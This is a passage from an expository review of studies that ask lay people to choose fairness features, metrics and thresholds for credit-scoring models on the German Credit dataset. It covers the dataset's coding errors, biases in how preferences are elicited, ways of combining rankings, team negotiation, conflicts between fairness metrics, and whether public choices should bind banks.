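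*Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* (Szepannek and Lübke, 2021) summarises the changes, which corrected 11 of the 20 features. Six had the wrong labels, including credit history, savings and foreign-worker status. One combined sex and marital status in a way that cannot be undone. Four looked like ordinary numbers but were codes for ranges. The table shows how these corrections affect five features that participants often chose.

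| Feature | What the 1994 version suggests | What the corrected documentation says |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Each person is recorded as male or female | One code covers both single men and women who are not single |
| Foreign-worker status | 96.3% are foreign workers | 3.7% are foreign workers |
| Telephone | Any registered telephone | A landline in the borrower's own name |
| Dependents | One person or two | Two codes, each standing for a range |
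| Length of residence | A number of years | Codes for ranges of years |

The error in gender affects every comparison of men and women. Suppose a share $m$ of the people labelled as women are really single men, everyone labelled as a man is one, and the model treats single men like other men. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1 - m) \times \text{true gap}$$

If half the "women" are men, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 5, and a model that should fail a 5% threshold may pass. Any women among the people labelled as men would shrink the gap further. Nobody knows $m$, so nobody can correct the result. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* advises treating experiments that extract sex from these data as "noisy at best".

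The foreign-worker error is different because swapping two labels doesn't change the size of the gap. It matters mainly to people who interpret the data, as participants did when they looked at the charts.

Telephone is not among the eleven corrected features, so its values are probably sound. But participants didn't know that these values referred to landlines. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, which the ranking study used for its descriptions, explains the feature as "Telephone number". The participant who complained about judging people by whether they leave a phone number may have had a good objection to a modern application form, but we can't tell from it what that person would have thought of the bank's question about landlines.

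The error about dependents undermines one participant's argument that the difference between one dependent and two was too small to matter. The two codes stand for ranges, so the real difference may be larger. Some people in the criteria study wanted to protect large families, and the software had to invent applicants with such families, but the records may even contain some.

The dataset also oversamples bad loans, which make up 30% of it but were only about 5% of the loans in the original sources, according to Szepannek and Lübke. Participants therefore saw a bank where default was about six times as common as in reality. This may have made it seem more important to treat bad risks equally, which equalized odds requires but equal opportunity does not.

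How much these problems matter depends on how researchers use the data. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) starts from the same dataset to study whether a decision system's information about people matches how they describe themselves. It argues that the age of the data and the excess of bad loans matter less for this purpose than for credit scoring. Luo and colleagues also accept that the dataset is dated but think patterns of reasoning are still informative. That seems right for a statement such as "age has nothing to do with repayment", which people can make without data, but it is less convincing for choices they made after looking at the results.

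### Explaining a choice can change it

The ranking study combined thinking aloud with follow-up questions. Judging by the meta-analysis described earlier, the follow-up questions are more likely than thinking aloud to have influenced people's choices.

In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam gave ratings that agreed less with those of trained tasters. One explanation is that people favour reasons that are easy to put into words, and then adjust their preferences to fit. It is easier to say that a telephone has nothing to do with a loan than to explain a vague unease about a question on housing. Follow-up questions might therefore have moved features like telephone up the lists. Researchers could test this by having half the participants choose without explaining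 why.

A more basic worry is that participants may have had no preferences about most of these features before the session. Slovic (1995) argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often work out what they want only when someone asks, so how they are asked affects their answer. In a well-known example, many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one but put a higher price on the second bet. Neither answer is obviously their real preference. Few people have ranked 20 facts about loan applicants before, so participants very likely formed their rankings partly during the session.

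The ten participants who changed their lists in the last task might have been learning, or they might have been making up preferences as they went along. Most of them cited relevance, which suggests a stable principle, but relevance can support many different rankings.

That 16 people changed nothing is not strong evidence of stable preferences either. They made both decisions within a couple of hours, and the software showed them their earlier list and let them keep it. Someone with no firm view would probably have left it unchanged.

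A better test would ask the same people again a few weeks later, starting from an empty list. Neither study reports doing this. The results would need careful interpretation, because two lists can overlap by chance. A person who picks six of the 20 features at random on both occasions will repeat, on average,

$$6 \times \frac{6}{20} = 1.8$$

of them. If the person always picks from the nine personal features but has no preference among them, the average overlap is $6 \times 6/9 = 4$. Repeating four features out of six would therefore show that someone cares about personal features in general, but not that they care about telephone in particular. An overlap of five or six would be better evidence.

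A repeat test might also find that the totals stay the same while individuals change their minds. For example, 15 people might list telephone both times, but not the same 15. That would matter little to a regulator who wants to know which features concern the public, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who treats each person's list as a firm instruction.

### How presentation changes judgements

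Van Berkel and colleagues directly tested the effect of presentation. Some people saw the data for each feature as written summaries, and others saw it as a scatterplot. Within each group, some saw the data split by outcome, such as whether borrowers had repaid, and others didn't. Everyone judged five features for lending and five for predicting reoffending.

People who saw scatterplots were less likely to want the algorithm to use a feature. The effect also differed between demographic features and those specific to the scenario, so changing the format could change the order of the features as well as the overall level of approval. People may have misread the plots, since earlier research found that many can't interpret them correctly. The ranking study relied heavily on graphs, bar charts and pie charts, and everyone had access to the same ones, so we can't tell from its results what people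 would have chosen from a written description.

Van Berkel and colleagues describe research by Kaur and others in which machine-learning practitioners took visualisations at face value instead of using them to look for problems in the data. If specialists do this, a warning that a chart may be biased, like the one in the ranking study, may not be enough to make lay participants sceptical.

Teaching people about fairness can also change their views. According to van Berkel and colleagues, Pierson surveyed university students before and after an hour of lecture and discussion on algorithmic fairness, and found that the computer science students' views had changed. The ranking study's participants spent nearly two hours with explanations of protected features and fairness metrics. This may have made their opinions better informed, but probably also less like those of people who have never had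 such a session.

The elicitation method can even reverse the result for a metric. Van Berkel and colleagues report that when Srivastava and others asked people to compare the results of two hypothetical algorithms side by side, demographic parity came closest to people's idea of fairness. In the ranking study, where people chose a metric after having the options explained, nobody chose demographic parity. The scenarios also differed, so the method may not be the whole explanation, but the ranking study is not enough to conclude that the public rejects demographic parity.

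The wording of the threshold question may have encouraged strict answers. The researchers explained that a higher percentage meant "the more unfairness you are saying you can live with". Few people would want to tell a researcher sitting beside them that they can live with a lot of unfairness. People might give higher numbers if asked more neutrally how large a gap should be before the bank has to rebuild its model, especially if they also learned what rebuilding would cost.

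### Did participants understand the metrics?

Participants in the criteria study finished by answering ten multiple-choice questions about fairness concepts. They averaged 88.9 out of 100, or about nine correct answers. The standard deviation was 14.5, so some people did noticeably worse. They took the test after writing their criteria, so they may have understood less when they made their choices.

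They also rated the workload on a standard questionnaire, where 21 is the heaviest. The average was 7.0, which Luo and colleagues describe as low, but it includes physical demand, which was slight for a task at a desk. Mental demand averaged 11.9 and effort 10.6. Most people thought they had done well, although two rated their own performance 17 on a scale where higher is worse.

The ranking study had no such test. Luo and colleagues say they verified that everyone understood the metrics by listening to participants think aloud. But some of the custom definitions are evidence against this, such as P16's, which was based on a mistaken belief about how two metrics are related. The researchers may have noticed such mistakes without correcting them, since they had committed not to guide anyone's decisions about fairness.

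Nine participants said understanding the metrics took considerable time and effort, and three complained of too much information. P27 found it hard to remember the different types of fairness and compare them at a glance. People struggling to keep eight definitions in mind may choose the one that is easiest to picture, and counterfactual fairness, the most popular choice, has an especially simple description.

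The ranking study's software scored 61.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the usual benchmark of 68. The average answer earned about 2.5 out of 4 points, only slightly better than the 2 points for a neutral answer. Luo and colleagues explain that questions about needing technical support lowered the score, and that they had designed the software for use with a researcher present. That makes the score less worrying for these sessions, but it also means the results may not carry over to people who use such a tool alone at home. A regulator would probably have to reach thousands of people that way.

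## What can be done when people's specifications disagree?

Suppose a bank wants to act on the 26 final lists from the ranking study but can check and repair only two features. Gender is an easy first choice, but the second depends on how the bank combines the lists.

| Feature | First places | Points (3, 2, 1) | Lists that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 14 | 50 | 21 |
| Age | 2 | 25 | 20 |
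| Telephone | 4 | 19 | 15 |
| Foreign-worker status | 2 | 19 | 21 |

If the bank counts only first places, telephone comes second. If it gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, age comes second. If it counts how many lists include each feature, foreign-worker status ties with gender for first place.

Telephone does well on first places because the people who care about it often care a lot, but 11 of the 26 left it out. Few people ranked age first, but eight ranked it second. The point values are arbitrary, though they would have to change a lot to alter the result. With two points for second place and one for third, a first place would have to be worth six points for telephone to tie with age.

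Another method compares features in pairs and ranks any feature a person left out below those they listed. Age beats telephone by 17 people to 8 and foreign-worker status by 15 to 11. Age is therefore probably the best choice for second place, although the 15 to 11 split could easily be due to chance.

A rule for combining people's rankings can allow for chance by treating small differences in average rank as ties. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) used this approach in *Negotiating AI fairness* to combine 48 people's rankings of four quantities that a model might equalise between groups. For financial decisions, people most wanted the model to recognise good cases equally often in each group, which is called equal opportunity. For identity checks, three of the four quantities tied. Having the same share of positive decisions in each group, the idea behind demographic parity, ranked below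 the leading options in both settings.

Counting is harder when people also choose metrics and thresholds. Luo and colleagues mention the option of taking the most popular feature-metric pairs and giving each its most common threshold. In the ranking study, the most popular pair with a single metric was telephone with counterfactual fairness, which six people chose. The bank would then start with telephone, even though 14 people put gender first, because the people who chose gender split their votes among seven kinds of metric. The six thresholds for telephone were 0%, 0.5%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 10%, so the bank would use 10%, which is the most common value but also the most lenient.

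### Negotiation in teams

In *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues had people negotiate instead of adding up their votes. The 18 decision subjects were aged 18 to 47 and worked with the German Credit data. Each first spent an hour alone with a researcher choosing their top three metrics.

| Metric | First choice | Second | Third | Points (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional statistical parity | 7 | 7 | 1 | 36 |
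| Consistency | 5 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 1 | 1 | 21 |

Two people ranked consistency and counterfactual fairness joint first, so the table counts these two people under both metrics. Equal opportunity and equalized odds were each one person's first choice. People also chose whether to apply group metrics to one feature at a time or to combinations, such as young women. Thirteen preferred combinations, four preferred single features, and one said it depended on the context.

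Even people with the same top three fairness metrics disagreed about thresholds. Three participants ranked counterfactual fairness first, conditional statistical parity second and equalized odds third, but the lowest score they would accept on individual metrics ranged from 85% to 99%.

The researchers then formed three teams of six, splitting up people with similar preferences. One person missed the team session, so 17 took part. Each team had an hour to agree on a metric, and every member had to approve the result. The researchers did not intervene, though they had a voting method ready in case a team got stuck.

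Team 1 mostly decided by majority vote. It chose combinations of features over single ones, dropped the three least popular metrics, and narrowed the choice to conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. The team then split three to three between these two. One member objected that group metrics could give someone a loan ahead of an equally qualified applicant just because of their group. Another replied that choosing individual fairness would be selfish, because society also needs equality between groups. They settled on conditional statistical parity as the main check, with counterfactual fairness as a second check when someone complains.

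Each member of Team 2 presented and defended their top three, but nobody changed their mind. The team then tried voting on a joint list, which also failed because members would accept only a unanimous result. One member then proposed conditional statistical parity followed by an individual metric. Five people wanted that metric to be counterfactual fairness, and the sixth wanted consistency as well, so the team included both.

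Team 3 held a debate in which two members did much of the talking. One led the argument for counterfactual fairness and the other for conditional statistical parity. The team agreed to apply counterfactual fairness first and conditional statistical parity second, and to include at least age and gender in the second check.

All three teams therefore ended up with the same two main metrics, conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. Some of this agreement existed before the discussions, since 15 of the 18 participants had conditional statistical parity in their top three. The discussions probably mattered more for counterfactual fairness. Consistency had more points, but only Team 2 kept it. In Team 1, one member argued against consistency because they would have to explain what counts as a "neighbour", a difficulty this person had not fully seen when working alone.

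The teams also reached agreement by using several metrics together, which let most people keep something they wanted. They did not have to agree on thresholds, which in Team 2 ranged from 0% to 30% for group metrics. If the model had a gap of 10 percentage points, some members of that team would have called it fair and others unfair. The study covered only gender, age and foreign-worker status, so the teams did not have to negotiate over other features, such as telephone.

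### Combining requirements in one model

Someone still has to build a model that follows the agreement. Luo and colleagues list three ways to combine metrics:

- **All must hold.** The model passes only if it meets every requirement.
- **Weighted sum.** Each departure from the ideal gets a weight, and the developer picks the model with the lowest total.
- **Strict order of priority.** The developer keeps the models that meet the first requirement, then picks the one that does best on the second.

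Suppose a developer has three models, and people want at most 4% on counterfactual fairness for gender and at most 4 points on conditional statistical parity.

| Model | Ratings that change when gender changes | Gap between comparable men and women |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 11 points |
| B | 6% | 5 points |
| C | 12% | 3 points |

If both requirements must hold, every model fails. With equal weights, the totals for A, B and C are 12, 11 and 15, so the developer picks B. If counterfactual fairness counts double, the totals are 13, 17 and 27, and the developer picks A. A strict order that puts counterfactual fairness first, as Team 3's did, also leads to A. The opposite order, which Teams 1 and 2 preferred, leads to C. So teams that agree on the metrics can still want different models.

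Each way of combining specifications has a drawback. A weighted sum adds percentages that mean different things, and it lets a good result on one feature make up for a bad result on another. Following a strict order of priority may mean losing a lot on the second requirement for a tiny gain on the first. Requiring a model to meet every specification gives the most demanding person control. In *EARN Fairness*, two people set a threshold of 0% for group metrics, so a model that satisfied everyone could have no gap between groups.

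#### Why some metrics conflict

Better engineering might produce a model D that meets both requirements in the example. Other combinations are impossible for any useful model. Let $b$ be the share of a group's applicants whose credit is good, $t$ the share of good risks that the model rates "good", and $f$ the share of bad risks that it rates "good". Equalized odds requires $t$ and $f$ to be the same in both groups. The outcome test compares how often a good rating is correct, which is

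$$\frac{tb}{tb + f(1-b)}$$

In the earlier example of 100 natives and 100 foreign workers, the model satisfies equalized odds. But a good rating is correct for 72 of the 76 natives who receive one (94.7%) and 54 of the 62 foreign workers who do (87.1%), a gap of 7.6 points on the outcome test. If the groups differ in $b$, the gap disappears only when $f = 0$, meaning the model never gives a bad risk a good rating.

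The same model also failed demographic parity, for a similar reason. When a model satisfies equalized odds, the gap in good ratings between the groups is

$$(t - f)(b_1 - b_0)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_0$ are the two groups' shares of good risks. If these shares differ, the gap is zero only when $t = f$, so that the model rates good and bad risks alike.

One participant in *EARN Fairness* ranked both equalized odds and the outcome test in their top three. They accepted gaps of up to 20 points, so the model in this example would satisfy them. Someone with a 5% threshold would have to give up one of the two metrics. Thresholds can therefore resolve some conflicts between metrics that would remain if exact equality were required.

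A model that rates everyone "good" meets every metric the studies offered except the outcome test. It would also satisfy all three teams' agreements and be only about six percentage points less accurate than the ranking study's model. But it would be useless to a bank, because it would never turn anyone down. So a specification also needs a minimum standard of accuracy, which neither the teams nor the participants in the ranking study had to set.

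Luo and colleagues suggest showing people the best available compromises, meaning the models that cannot improve on one requirement without doing worse on another. Models A, B and C are examples. People might find it easier to choose among such models than to set weights in advance.

### Retraining a model on people's judgements

Researchers can also avoid specifications by asking people about single decisions and retraining the model on their answers. The two studies in *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* did this with a large set of loan applications. When someone called a decision unfair, the researchers added that application to the training data with the opposite outcome. In some versions, they also used the changes people made to feature weights.

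In the first study, 58 people had 20 minutes to judge decisions and never saw how their answers affected the model. In the second, the software retrained the model as each of 66 people worked. They could see how its accuracy and fairness changed, and could undo their last answer.

The table shows the results of the researchers pooling everyone's answers into one model. The approval ratio is the lowest group's approval rate divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. The ranges cover different ways of retraining.

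| Measure | Study 1 before | Study 1 after | Study 2 before | Study 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 65.0–66.1% | 69.9% | 68.0–69.2% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.78–0.83 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.71 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.53–0.63 |

Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both studies. In the first, approval ratios improved slightly, and equal-opportunity gaps shrank by an average of 7% of their original size. In the second, approval rates became less equal by gender and age, even though people could see these figures while they worked.

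Pooling may be part of the reason. The researchers also trained a separate model on each person's answers. They measured average odds difference, which averages the gaps between groups among good risks and among bad risks. For age, most people made their own model fairer by this measure, and the average across personal models fell from 0.34 to about 0.32. In the pooled models, it rose to between 0.39 and 0.42. Many people had judged the same applications because the software showed them in the same order, so the pooled data contained repeated applications, possibly with conflicting outcomes.

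Approval ratios may also miss what these people wanted. Before the second study's task, 31 of the 66 participants chose to define fairness as treating everyone equally, whether or not the law protects them. The researchers matched this definition to counterfactual fairness, which hardly changed in the pooled models. Another 25 chose to define fairness as not putting legally protected groups at a disproportionate disadvantage, which approval ratios measure better.

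Retraining also lets people cheat, since someone could call fair decisions unfair to make the model worse for a group they dislike. In the first study, about a quarter of participants made approval rates less equal by gender in their personal models, perhaps unintentionally. Before researchers can discard bad answers, they have to define "bad", which means choosing a fairness metric after all.

### Should lay people's choices be binding?

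Someone has to decide how much weight to give the combined answers. One view is that the people affected should help set the standard because they bear the consequences. Gibin and colleagues argue that technical decisions about fairness are also political, since they favour some people over others, and that experts overlook concerns that others raise. They interviewed 29 experts and ran a survey and workshops with groups at risk of discrimination, including migrants and women at risk of social exclusion. Only the lay people asked for flexibility (room for a person's circumstances), but they did not mention robustness (a system's ability to cope with unexpected conditions), which mattered to the computer scientists. This supports including lay people but not leaving every decision to them.

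The opposing view is that protection against discrimination should not be put to a vote, because it exists partly to guard minorities against what majorities prefer. Suppose 30 of a bank's 1,000 customers are disabled, and all 30 rank disability first, but nobody else lists it. Disability gets 3% of the first places, while telephone got 15% in the ranking study. The customers who most need the protection have too few votes to secure it. People may also overlook risks they don't face. One of Gibin and colleagues' respondents was comfortable with AI making decisions "because I am an educated white young male".

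Luo and colleagues warn that following the most popular choices may not prevent unfairness if the bias is widespread in society, and that negotiation doesn't remove such bias either.

Lay lists could add to a legal minimum without replacing it. The bank would have to check the features the law protects, however people voted, and could then add telephone, dependents or loan purpose. A strict order of priority suits this arrangement because it guarantees that the legally protected features come first, which a weighted sum would not. If closing a gap for people without telephones widened the gap between men and women beyond the legal limit, the bank would have to protect women first.

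For this to work, the minimum has to include metrics and thresholds as well as a list of features. Most of the laws discussed earlier don't set a maximum gap, and participants could be lenient. One person in the ranking study accepted a 40% gap for gender. If the law set a limit for each metric, lay people could tighten it but not loosen it. Minorities would still be exposed wherever the law doesn't protect them, because additions to the list would depend on votes.

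Calling people's choices binding can also mean several things. Gibin and colleagues cite a scale of participation that starts with consultation, moves to including people's values in the design, then to letting them decide on features, and ends with ownership, where they help decide what the system is for. A bank could ask customers for rankings, ignore the rankings, and still advertise that it had involved the public, which critics call "participation washing".

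Unequal power could distort a real negotiation too. Gibin and colleagues argue that negotiations tend to favour those who already have more power, and that vulnerable people often get too little room to speak. Their interviews and workshops show that people worry about this, but the study didn't measure how power changes the outcome. *EARN Fairness* reports a small example in which two people dominated Team 3, even though all its members were decision subjects with nothing at stake. A bank's representatives would also control the data and know far more about the model than decision subjects would.

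Luo and colleagues suggest displaying everyone's preferences and having people give short written reasons, which might help quieter members. They leave open whether the display should include names. Larger groups might have to choose representatives, and a minority could lose its voice in that selection instead.

The decision rule also affects the outcome. Because Team 2 insisted on unanimity, one person got consistency added to the agreement. If a bank also took part, the same rule would let it keep its current model by refusing every proposal.
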